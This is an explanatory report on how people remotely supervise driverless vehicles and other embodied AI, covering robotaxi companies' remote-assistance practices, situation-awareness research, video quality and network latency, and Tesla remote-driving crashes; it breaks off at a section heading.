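# Can humans oversee AI systems acting in the physical world from a distance?

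## What does it mean to oversee a machine from a distance?

Remote supervision means watching, advising or controlling a machine from a place where the supervisor cannot directly see, hear or touch it. A pilot who flies a drone from a ground station does this, and so does a surgeon who moves a robot's instruments inside a patient in another city. AI software now drives taxis and trucks with no human driver on board, and it is beginning to control delivery drones and general-purpose robots. AI systems that sense and act through a machine are usually called embodied AI. When one of them reaches a situation it cannot handle, a person somewhere else has to help, and this is a newer form of remote supervision.

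Robotaxis are the best documented case, at least in the United States. Much of what the public knows about their remote staff comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Executives answered for six of the companies, and Interiano (2026) answered for the trucking company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

### The supervision loop

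Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how remote staff work at the company, the leading US robotaxi operator. In one ordinary example, a vehicle approaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and its software cannot tell which lane they close. Suppose the vehicle stops and sends a question to an operations centre. A person there looks at the scene on a screen and picks a lane, and the vehicle drives on. In its letter to Markey, Waymo put the average time from question to answer at "a matter of seconds".

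The difficulties of remote supervision all enter somewhere along this loop, so it is worth going round it slowly.

The vehicle's cameras and other sensors first record the street, and its software identifies objects in the recordings and predicts where each will go next. The vehicle sends a question to a remote operator only if the software detects that something does not fit. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one and its calculations show no uncertainty, the vehicle sends no question.

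The vehicle then encodes its sensor data because there is too much to send over the wireless network as it is, and software at the other end decodes the data and may change them again for display, as Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road*. Some information never reaches the supervisor. Staff at Motional, another robotaxi company, receive data from the exterior cameras and sensors but no picture or sound from the cabin, according to Motional's letter. Remote supervisors also can't feel the road surface or the wind. Transmission adds latency, which is the delay between an event and its appearance to the supervisor, or between a command and its execution. A latency figure means little unless the reader knows whether it covers one direction or the round trip.

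Next, the person has to perceive the scene and decide. Waymo gives its staff live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the vehicle has detected, and lets them rewind. Staff use these to try to build situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver in the car builds this awareness over the whole trip, but a remote assistant who receives a question from an unfamiliar vehicle starts with none. People who watch for rare signals also detect fewer of them the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and a machine that seldom goes wrong produces few signals to detect. Each person may also have too many machines to oversee. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles.

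The person's answer travels back over the same network, which adds a second delay. The answer is based on the street as the person saw it before that delay.

Finally, the vehicle acts. Waymo's software keeps using its own sensors while it waits and after the answer arrives, and if the scene has changed in the meantime, the question may no longer need an answer. If the vehicle then hits someone, it is hard to say who is responsible. The software moved the vehicle based on a person's answer to a question that the company's engineers had designed, and a manager had decided how many other questions that person would get in the same hour.

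Sometimes no answer comes, or the connection drops. Designers then rely on the minimal risk condition, the safest state a machine can reach by itself when it cannot continue. For road vehicles, *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition". That usually means pulling over to the roadside. A drone has no roadside, so its safest state is harder to choose.

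### Who controls the motion

The cone example shows only one of the jobs that remote staff do. The jobs differ most in who moves the machine.

| Role | What the person does | Who controls the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Watches the machine from afar in order to notice trouble and step in | The machine, until the person steps in |
| Remote assistance | Answers the machine's questions or suggests a course | The machine |
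| Remote driving, also called teleoperation | Steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle, or moves a robot's joints, directly from afar | The person |
| On-site presence | Stays close enough to perceive the machine directly and to act on it or its surroundings by hand | The machine, until the person takes over |

The engineering association SAE International defines remote assistance and remote driving for road vehicles in its standard J3016. Remote assistance is "event-driven" information or advice given to a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving means performing part or all of the driving task in real time, including braking, steering and accelerating. California's regulators changed their definitions to match after companies objected to the earlier wording, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

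Shi and colleagues argue that whether a remote person is driving a vehicle or assisting it depends on what the vehicle does with the person's input. Suppose a vehicle has stopped in front of something its software cannot interpret, perhaps only a shadow, and a person at a desk with a steering wheel and pedals steers straight over it. Driving software senses, plans a path, and then acts on the steering and brakes. The person has assisted if the software treats the movement of the wheel as confirmation that the object is safe to cross and then plans its own path, but has driven if the input goes straight to the controllers and actuators.

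This is a good test because it identifies who moves the vehicle, regardless of the equipment involved. But outsiders cannot apply it without knowing how the software works. For example, Waymo has built a tool for vehicles that stop in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee could prompt such a vehicle to roll forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey that it has no remote drivers and that nobody had used the tool outside training. Whether the prompt would count as remote driving depends on the stage at which the software takes it in, which Waymo did not explain.

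Shi and colleagues do not count monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because it always serves some further purpose. A remote driver must watch the vehicle, and a remote assistant may. That is reasonable for engineers, but the distinction matters for oversight because only someone who is watching can notice trouble that the software has missed. Companies that all describe their work as assistance differ in whether their staff watch the vehicles. Waymo's assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle; they wait in a pool for the next request. Tesla's watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a vehicle at will. At Zoox, a robotaxi company, remote staff do monitor the fleet, though its general counsel added that they are not "in the loop" until a request arrives.

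A person on site may be assigned to oversee the machine or may just happen to be nearby. California's rules require a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, watch both the road and the software, and take over immediately when needed. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an unplanned case, in which a police officer at the scene of a shooting got into a Waymo vehicle after about 30 seconds. The officer, in contact with the company, then needed nearly a minute to disengage the software and drive the vehicle into a parking garage.

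A remote person can do only some of this work. After a Waymo vehicle hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). If the student had needed first aid, someone at the scene would have had to give it. Waymo sends roadside staff to retrieve vehicles that cannot resume driving, and Motional may send field staff when its remote agents cannot resolve a problem.

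"A human in the loop" is therefore a poor description of any system. It means only that a person takes part somewhere. It leaves open whether that person can start the exchange or only reply, whether the machine can refuse the reply, and whether anyone could physically reach the machine. German law allows two very different roles that both fit the phrase. Since 2021 it has provided for a "technical supervisor" of driverless vehicles, who can approve or suggest a manoeuvre and can deactivate the vehicle, but has no general duty to watch it continuously. The vehicle must check every suggestion and refuse any that would endanger someone. Since December 2025, under an ordinance limited to five years, Germany has also allowed remote driving on public roads, where a person at a desk drives the vehicle.

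### What seven companies told a US senator

The best survey of current practice is *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 31 March. On 3 February 2026 Markey had sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often remote staff intervene, where they work, what qualifications they have, how long signals take and how the companies protect the connection. His staff then followed up with more questions.

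The inquiry is limited as evidence because it rests on what the companies chose to write, and Markey's staff describe no visits to operations centres. The senator also wants regulation. On the day of publication, he asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and said he was working on a bill (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). But the companies' letters are public, so readers can check his summary against them, and it matches them on the question of roles.

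Six companies answered that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles, and most of them said that the staff could not. May Mobility wrote that its agents have "zero direct access to controls", and Aurora wrote that its trucks' design does not allow for remote operation. Waymo's account has some outside support. TÜV SÜD, a certification body, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and spent several days at one of the company's facilities. It examined, among other things, whether the work was assistance or driving. Waymo reports that the audit confirmed that the company follows the industry's best practice for remote assistance.

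Tesla is the exception. Its staff may take direct control of a vehicle after every other intervention has failed. They can do so only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla explains in its letter that this allows a remote driver to move an awkwardly placed vehicle without waiting for a first responder or company representative to recover it.

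The companies defend remote assistance mainly by arguing that the vehicle stays in control and can reject bad advice. Zoox wrote that even if a remote employee's picture is out of date, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Aurora said its trucks follow a suggestion "only if and when" they can do so safely. Waymo pointed to a video in which a vehicle waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

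That defence is convincing for the cyclist, whom the vehicle's own sensors had detected. It is much less convincing when the vehicle sends a question because its software cannot settle the matter, since the software then has little to check the answer against. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

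Shi and colleagues describe a general problem in which an assistant tells a vehicle that an area is drivable although its software has detected an object there. The software may then disregard the object, and the vehicle may enter conditions it was not designed for. Its collision avoidance is no longer reliable there, so its right to reject advice is weakest when the advice matters most. Shi and colleagues think a person must keep watching until the manoeuvre is over.

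None of the seven companies disclosed how often such exchanges happen. Markey had asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the proportion in which human input changed the vehicle's plan. Aurora replied that the frequency "varies". Tesla skipped the question and cited trade secrets at the end of its letter, and Nuro cited security and confidentiality. May Mobility argued that its rate changes too quickly to be informative, and that the companies' numbers would mislead without a standard measure. Waymo claimed commercial secrecy too, but also argued that a raw count of requests would reveal little about how well its vehicles drive, because they send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and the software resolves the vast majority before a person answers.

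The objection has some merit, because a company whose vehicles send requests early and often may well be running the safer service. But it applies to the number of requests, and hardly at all to the other figure that Markey wanted and Waymo also withheld, the proportion of sessions in which a person changed the plan.

Motional came closest to giving a number. It wrote that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. The change suggests that the software has become better at getting around them. Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so these percentages don't show whether its vehicles need people more or less often than they did four years ago.

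## What does a remote supervisor see, and what is missed?

Remote staff who advise or drive a robotaxi know the street almost entirely through a screen. In 1995 Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with machines, published what became the standard model of situation awareness. It divides awareness into three levels, and distance damages each differently.

Endsley called the levels perception (noticing a cyclist, say), comprehension (working out what the cyclist and the rest of the scene mean together) and projection (anticipating what will happen next). Each level builds on the one below, so a driver who has not noticed the cyclist cannot predict where the cyclist will go. A driver can also notice everything in the scene and still misunderstand what is happening.

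### What distance takes away

Perception suffers most obviously, because a remote driver cannot turn their head to see more and has only the view that cameras and screens provide. Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, recruited 15 people at the Swedish truck maker Scania to oversee ten simulated automated trucks. Sometimes the participants had to drive a truck themselves, for example through a puddle that its sensors could not confirm was safe. They struggled to get an overview because the field of view at the driving desk was narrow, and they made little use of the other camera views, which were on a second desk. Several also missed incoming alarms. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that the driving simulator had flaws, so the study shows the effects of a poor workstation, and a better one might cause much less harm.

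Operators who can turn a robot's camera can lose track of where it is pointing. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, which the researchers Holly Yanco and Jill Drury later analysed, an operator turned the camera to look at something and forgot to turn it back. He thought he was looking straight ahead when the camera was pointing 90 degrees to the left, and he drove the robot into the crowd. Someone on foot could hardly make this mistake, because people can feel which way their head is turned.

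Depth is also harder to judge on a screen. As a person moves, near objects shift across their view faster than distant ones, which is called motion parallax. A forward-facing camera weakens this cue, and video compression blurs fine detail that would also help in judging depth. Drivers judge speed partly from the push of the seat and the vibration of the tyres, which a supervisor at a desk does not feel. Ships' crews often switch off the autopilot in rough seas and steer by hand to feel how the ship is moving, but a crew on shore cannot feel that motion.

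Microphones can send sound, but the supervisor has to hear it over the noise of the operations centre. Smells are not transmitted, so a remote supervisor learns of an overheating brake or a fuel leak only if a sensor detects it or someone at the scene calls. The supervisor is also in no physical danger, and some remote drivers have said the work feels like a game.

To understand a scene, a remote supervisor needs context that a camera may not capture. A driver might edge through a crowd that has spilled onto the road, but would stop if the crowd had gathered round an injured person. Both crowds may look like a row of backs on a forward camera. A driver at the scene could hear shouting, or lower the window and ask what had happened.

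In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people remotely monitored between three and nine automated vehicles in a simulation of Coventry, England, and had to decide which were stuck. For each vehicle, they saw forward video, a timer showing how long it had been stationary, and a short text message about why it had stopped. Of their unnecessary interventions, 53.7% came while passengers were getting in or out. Participants complained that they could not tell how boarding was going, and one said that the longer they went without news, the more convinced they became that the vehicle had malfunctioned.

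The length of the stops probably explains part of this. Passenger stops lasted about 45 seconds on average, compared with 21 seconds at traffic lights, and participants intervened more in long stops of every kind. Still, someone on the pavement would have seen a passenger struggling with a suitcase and known to wait. Participants suggested adding a camera inside the vehicle or providing more messages.

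All these losses make projection harder, since nobody can predict where a car will be in three seconds without a fair idea of its distance and speed. Projection also depends on small signals from other people, such as a pedestrian glancing at the traffic before stepping out or another driver waving someone through, and a compressed image can easily lose them. The image is also slightly old when it arrives, so a remote driver has to predict where things are now as well as where they will be.

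### Starting from nothing, and losing track

A remote assistant who has just joined has not yet built up awareness of the situation, while a monitor who has been watching for an hour may have lost it.

People get the gist of a picture in a fraction of a second, but building enough situation awareness to drive takes much longer. In 2017 Lu and colleagues showed people videos of traffic on a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the layout. Participants needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to place the other cars, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast those cars were moving relative to their own. This fits Endsley's order, with positions first and movement later.

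Drivers already sitting in an automated car seem much quicker. Eriksson and Stanton found in 2017 that drivers on real roads took about three seconds on average to resume control when the car prompted them. The two results are not directly comparable, because Eriksson and Stanton measured how soon people resumed driving, and a person can take hold of the wheel before understanding the traffic.

The most relevant numbers come from field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles that Scholtz and colleagues reported in 2004. The remote operator needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle's request for help specified that its planned route had failed, but 162 seconds on average when the request gave no cause. Without a stated cause, then, the operator spent most of that time finding out what the problem was. Interfaces have improved a great deal since 2004, and a robotaxi assistant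 today is surely faster.

This helps to explain why robotaxi companies have their software send narrow questions. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" from question to answer is hard to reconcile with Lu's figures if the assistant must understand the whole street, but quite plausible if the assistant only has to say which lane some cones have closed. However, a narrow question also directs the assistant's attention, and if the danger is elsewhere in the scene, a few seconds may not be enough to find it. Even a question about the right thing can get a wrong answer, as the Austin school bus case showed.

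Even people who monitor an automated system continuously often don't know what led up to a problem. They are slow to take over when the system fails because they have stopped following what it was doing. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a simulated car navigation task. Participants chose routes with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They were given one of five levels of automation, from no help to a program that made every decision by itself. Then the program failed and the participants had to choose alone. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure and had understood the situation less well. These effects were smaller for participants who had kept some part in the decisions.

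Endsley and Kiris found that participants under full automation still knew the basic facts in front of them but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for the task. They thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it. If they were right, lapses of attention are only part of the problem with monitoring. A supervisor could watch the right screen all day and still not fully understand the situation, and more or better cameras would not fix that.

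Both problems therefore exist in the robotaxi industry today. Waymo's assistants face the cold start, while Zoox's staff, who monitor the fleet, are more likely to lose track.

### Being aware and feeling aware

All of this assumes that researchers can measure awareness. The two common ways to do it measure different things.

Endsley's own method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the displays, and asks what was happening. The computer has recorded the true state of the simulation, so each answer can be scored as right or wrong.

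Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used a version of this method in an aircraft simulator. Thirty-one participants handled radio calls, fuel pumps and other tasks for 24 minutes. The researchers interrupted them twelve times and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time, six for each of the three levels. Participants might have to say whether a certain pump was on (perception), whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling (comprehension), or whether the tank would drop below its limit within 30 seconds (projection). The comprehension question requires knowing the state of every pump connected to the tank. Guessing gets half the answers right, so only scores well above half show much awareness.

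Nobody can freeze a real street in this way, so Smith and colleagues tried to estimate awareness using sensors for brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweat. On data not used to fit the statistical models, these signals predicted about 36% of the variation in total scores, but none of the variation in comprehension. This weakens the case for putting such sensors in an operations centre, because comprehension is the level of awareness that automation damaged in Endsley and Kiris's study.

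The other common method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), just asks people. After a task they rate ten items, which fall into three groups: how demanding the situation was, how much attention they could supply, and how well they understood it. The score is

awareness = understanding + supply − demand.

SART is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the task. But a person who never noticed the cyclist has no reason to rate their own understanding as low. The score also goes up whenever the task feels easier, even if the person knows no more about the scene. When Endsley and three colleagues compared the methods in 1998, SAGAT measured what people knew, while SART was more closely tied to how confident they were and how well they thought they had done. A later study of licensed control-room operators found that demand and supply ratings varied with workload ratings, and only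 the understanding ratings were distinct.

These weaknesses matter for one of the most recent experiments on remote monitoring, reported in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. About ten seconds into each trial, up to three other vehicles or drones converged on the car or drone at 15 metres per second. They could come from eight directions around the car, and from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants then had unlimited time to report how many there had been, where they came from and in what order.

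Participants had video from four cameras, a vest that vibrated at a spot matching the direction of each hazard, or both. The mean SART scores were as follows.

| Information available | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Vest only, screens off | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Video and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 |

The drone was harder to follow, as expected given the extra directions. More surprisingly, people who could see nothing rated themselves more aware than people who had video. Wang and colleagues conclude that touch alone is enough to make people aware of hazards. That may be fair for this task, since the vibrations marked exactly what participants had to report. On a real street, the vest would warn only of hazards that the software had already detected, and the wearer could not tell from the vibrations what they were.

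The experiment is good evidence that vibration makes monitoring feel more manageable, but weak evidence that it helps people notice more. For the drone, the vest-only score was about 5.5 points higher than the video-only score, and roughly three fifths of that difference came from participants rating the situation as less demanding. Ratings for understanding also rose, but across both vehicles the increase over video alone was statistically significant only when people had both the vest and the video. Wang and colleagues do not give the accuracy of the participants' reports, so the ratings cannot be compared with it.

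### How good does the picture have to be?

Operators probably miss more when vehicles compress their video heavily, but the evidence is limited for such an important question.

In *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 25 people in Munich each completed five remote drives in a simulator. The routes included a box rolling into the road, a construction site and pedestrians getting off a bus. The researchers varied the delay and the video's bitrate, the amount of data used per second. The bitrate was 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second, except in a best-case drive at 9,000.

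Bitrate had no reliable effect on crashes. The estimated crash rate with the better video was 0.86 times the rate with the worse video, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 3.30, so better video could have greatly reduced crashes, made no difference, or considerably increased them. Crashes were too rare among the 25 participants to tell. The speed results were slightly clearer. With the longest delay, participants who had the 2,000-kilobit video drove within 2 km/h of their best-case speed, but the researchers could not establish this for the 500-kilobit video.

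In an earlier experiment from the same university, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly people reacted to events as the picture got worse. The two heaviest levels of compression slowed reactions significantly. At a milder level, participants felt that the picture was hurting their performance, although their reactions had not measurably slowed. So people can also be too cautious when judging their own limits. But reaction times can be measured only for events that people notice, and neither experiment shows how many hazards people miss altogether because of bad video.

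These experiments also didn't have anyone do the same task on site. Even the best-case drive in Munich was remote. The results can show that one display works better than another, but they cannot measure how much is lost by not being there.

Text and colour on the display may influence supervisors more than the video does. In Bogg and Birrell's simulation, participants intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle's message requested help, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not. The border of the video normally turned amber once a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. When the researchers secretly withheld this signal, participants intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. They had apparently taken the amber border as a sign that the software had detected the stop and was handling it.

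Relying on these messages is sensible as long as they are accurate, and following nine vehicles at once would be difficult without them. But much of what the supervisor sees is then the software's interpretation. If that interpretation is wrong, the supervisor has to notice the error by checking a video feed they have learned to treat as secondary.

### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Evidence from real streets is scarce, and the clearest cases involve Tesla, which lets remote staff drive its cars. *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, an article on the news site Electrek, describes three crashes that Tesla reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

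The first crash happened in Austin in July 2025. The software failed to move the car forward, and the safety monitor, an employee on board, requested support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Electrek reported that someone was injured but did not need hospital treatment.

The second crash was also in Austin, in January 2026. The safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator took over while the car was stationary. The operator then drove straight ahead in clear weather, hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, and scraped the front left of the car, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), which reproduces Tesla's filing.

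The third happened in Houston in May 2026. An empty car had stopped on a dead-end road, and a remote operator was trying to get it out when it went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump". The car was moving at 2 mph, and the damage was minor.

The filings do not establish that these crashes were failures of remote perception, although in each case the operator hit a stationary object at low speed. Tesla did not report what the operators could see, how old the images were, or whether the operators misjudged a distance or made a mistake with the controls. A driver in the car could also have missed a stump in long grass. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that a safety monitor was in the car in each of the two Austin crashes. The monitor presumably had a direct view of the fence or the barricade, but Tesla did not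 explain whether the monitor saw the danger or had time to act.

The crashes are also weak evidence of how risky remote driving is overall, because Tesla does not publish how often its operators take over. Nobody outside the company can tell whether three crashes came from thirty interventions or thirty thousand. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is true by definition because the reports cover only crashes.

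The true count may be higher than three. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the blogger Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, counted five in NHTSA's data by late November. In two of them, Motorhead writes, Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the driver field, and only the written narrative showed that one was driving. Tesla kept its narratives confidential until May 2026, so outsiders had no way to find such cases before then. Motorhead adds that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote operator driving. This is expected, since both companies say that their staff do not drive, and it is not evidence of whether their remote assistants see any better than Tesla's.

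### What a person on the spot cannot see

A remote operator can see some things that a person in the car cannot. A driver has one viewpoint and several blind spots, and cannot look ahead and behind at once. Cameras around the vehicle remove most of those blind spots. Video images are flat, but lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can show the operator how far away objects are in numbers. Software can also draw a possible path over the video, or mark something that a building hides from the camera.

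Replay may be the biggest advantage. Waymo's assistants can rewind the recording, which partly makes up for arriving late. They can see, for example, that three other cars have just driven round the cones on the left. Staff in an operations centre can also know about a road closure that no driver in the street has heard of, and an assistant who is unsure may be able to ask a colleague at the next desk, whereas most taxi drivers have to decide alone.

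These aids help only when people use them, and each takes time to look at. Andersson's participants ignored camera views one desk away. They also made little use of the map and preferred a simple diagram of the time gaps between trucks, because their job was to keep the trucks evenly spaced. Work by Drury and colleagues on remote robots suggests that maps help operators know where the machine is and video helps them know what is around it, so operators need both and have to divide their attention. Virtual reality headsets let operators look around by turning their heads and can restore some sense of depth, but they can also cause motion sickness because the operator's eyes register movement that the body does not feel.

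How much a supervisor loses by being remote depends on the task. When a vehicle has stopped safely and someone must decide which way it should go, replay and a wider view can make up for much of the loss, and a remote assistant may even be better informed than a driver who has just pulled up. Steering past a kerb or over rough ground is harder to do remotely because it depends on the cues that screens convey worst, which are distance at close range and the feel of the ground under the wheels.

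## How much delay can remote supervision tolerate?

Even with a perfect picture, a remote supervisor sees the street after a short delay, and the reply takes time to reach the vehicle. A delay of a few tenths of a second can be too long for someone driving the vehicle, but someone advising it can often take several seconds.

### Where the time goes

In remote driving, the network may account for only a small part of the delay. A camera captures the scene, a computer compresses the images, the network carries them to the supervisor, and a second computer decodes and displays them. Then the person has to react. The steering wheel at the desk converts its position into data, the network carries the command back, the vehicle's computer processes it, and a motor (the actuator) turns the wheels.

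In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured the video and steering delays between a remote driver and a real car parked in Luxembourg. To measure the video delay, they put a small light in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the remote screen. To measure the steering delay, they put motion sensors on the remote driver's steering wheel and the car's. Over commercial 4G and 5G networks, the two delays added up to about 500 milliseconds on average, not counting human reaction time. The steering delay accounted for up to 60% of the total.

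A faster network would not have helped much. In an earlier 5G trial at the same university, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured a network round trip of only 28 ms (*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*). A driving command and the car's acknowledgement took 47 ms on average, but the video took 202 ms to get from camera to screen, and the car's steering could lag up to 750 ms behind a command. The researchers judged the system safe only below 20 km/h.

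Measured steering delays also depend on when timing stops. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) reported median steering delays between 768 and 931 ms, far more than the roughly 300 ms that the same group's 2026 results imply. Much of the difference is probably because the older sensors reacted when the steering wheel passed a fixed point, while the newer ones react when it starts to move. A remote driver needs both numbers, because a car that starts to turn promptly may still take most of a second to turn far enough.

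Average delay is a poor guide to the worst moments because delay varies. Engineers call this variation jitter, and it is a problem in itself because a driver can learn to steer slightly early to allow for a constant delay, but not for one that keeps changing. In tests with a stationary car, Provost and colleagues found that the median steering delay was 56 ms longer over 5G than over WiFi, but the middle half of the measurements spanned only 105 ms over 5G and 198 ms over WiFi. They argue that steadiness often matters more than a small difference in the median.

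They also drove the car at about 10 km/h. In one set of runs, 1.4% of the steering delays exceeded one second, and in another, 5.4% did. The runs differed only in how the researchers synchronised their clocks, which cannot have delayed the steering, so the difference is probably ordinary variation. Even 1.4% is a lot for someone who is constantly correcting the steering.

Complete loss of the link needs to be assessed separately from delay, because average delay is calculated only from the messages that arrived. A company could therefore report a low average delay for a link that fails every afternoon in the same tunnel.

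### Why late steering makes a car weave

Suppose a car drifts to the left and the remote driver steers right to bring it back. Because of the delay, the driver still sees the car on the left after it has returned to the middle, keeps steering right, and overshoots. The driver then corrects to the left, again too late. If the corrections are late enough, each swing is wider than the last.

Control engineers can calculate when this happens. Think of the drift as a regular wave with a frequency measured in radians per second, where a full cycle is 2π radians, or 360 degrees. A delay makes each correction arrive later in the cycle, and the size of this extra phase lag is

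extra phase lag = frequency × delay.

The frequency to check is the crossover frequency, at which the loop's correction is exactly as large as the error it responds to. If the total lag there reaches 180 degrees, a correction that should cancel the error adds to it instead. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop can take before that point. The largest delay anyone can add is therefore

maximum added delay = phase margin ÷ crossover frequency,

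with the phase margin in radians. For example, take a loop with a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second and a phase margin of 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians. It becomes unstable with 0.785 ÷ 3 = 0.26 seconds of added delay. As a check, one cycle at that frequency takes about 2.1 seconds, and 45 degrees is an eighth of a cycle.

Only the total delay matters in this calculation, whether it comes from the video or the commands. Gentler steering allows for more delay. With the same phase margin, a driver with a crossover frequency of 1 radian per second could tolerate about 0.79 seconds, but would respond more slowly to a bend or a gust of wind.

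The formula assumes that the driver keeps steering the same way. Real drivers notice the lag, slow down and anticipate, so the formula is better for explaining why a limit exists than for predicting a particular driver's limit. Driving also gets worse well before the loop becomes unstable.

### What happened when researchers added delay

In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) tested this in simulation, with software in place of the driver. The program received delayed video from a car's front camera and tried to keep the car in its lane at 30 km/h. They ran it 30 times with each of six combinations of delay. The third column is the sum of the median delays they measured in the two directions, including the delay the system already had.

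| Added video delay | Added command delay | Measured delay, both directions | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | about 70 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | about 145 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | about 220 ms | 50% |
| 225 ms | 0 ms | about 295 ms | 37% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | about 295 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | about 395 ms | 10% |

Khalil and Kwon summarise their results as a fall in success rate from 100% to below 50% as one-way video delay rises from 150 to 225 ms. Their detailed results show the steepest fall at slightly shorter delays, since half the runs had already failed with 150 ms added.

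They attribute the failures to phase lag, and the two rows with a total delay of about 295 ms support this explanation. One had all its added delay in the video and the other had a third of it in the commands, yet the program completed 11 runs in one case and 9 in the other. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues review a 2006 experiment with real robots by Luck and colleagues, which likewise found that the direction of the delay did not affect the results.

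The exact thresholds deserve less trust. Even without added delay, the program was more than 2.3 metres off its path about 5% of the time, so it was not very stable to begin with. It also kept aiming for the same speed however late the video was, whereas a sensible person would slow down. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) raises a similar concern about its own simulations, so it also tested people driving a scale-model car over a real wireless network.

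Experiments with people show a more gradual decline. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten volunteers steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick and delayed their commands by 0 to 500 ms, in steps of 100 ms. The first statistically significant loss of both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 ms, but with only ten people, a smaller loss at 200 ms could easily have gone undetected. Brain recordings changed earlier, between 100 and 200 ms, which suggests that the volunteers were working harder before their driving got measurably worse.

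Chen and colleagues propose a maximum delay of 400 ms because the brain signals levelled off there. That limit looks too high. The volunteers had already become slower and less accurate by that point, and Chen and colleagues themselves think the signals levelled off because people had no more mental effort to give.

The difficulty of the task matters too. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues in which an added 150 ms did not significantly impair remote driving. An added 300 ms clearly impaired it on harder manoeuvres, such as driving between pylons, but people could often cope at low speed. In Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' own simulator, participants changed steering direction more often with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms, which looks like a mild version of the weaving the theory predicts. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high,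 but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6, so the increase may be due to chance. Even in the best case, there was a delay of about 413 ms between turning the wheel and seeing the effect on screen, so the experiment cannot show how well the same people would have driven with almost no delay.

Together, these experiments suggest that direct control starts to get worse between 150 and 300 ms of added delay, and sooner when the driving is fast or intricate. Nobody has found a single safe limit, and the Luxembourg team's reviews of earlier work cite recommended or tolerable limits from 170 to 500 ms.

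### Move and wait

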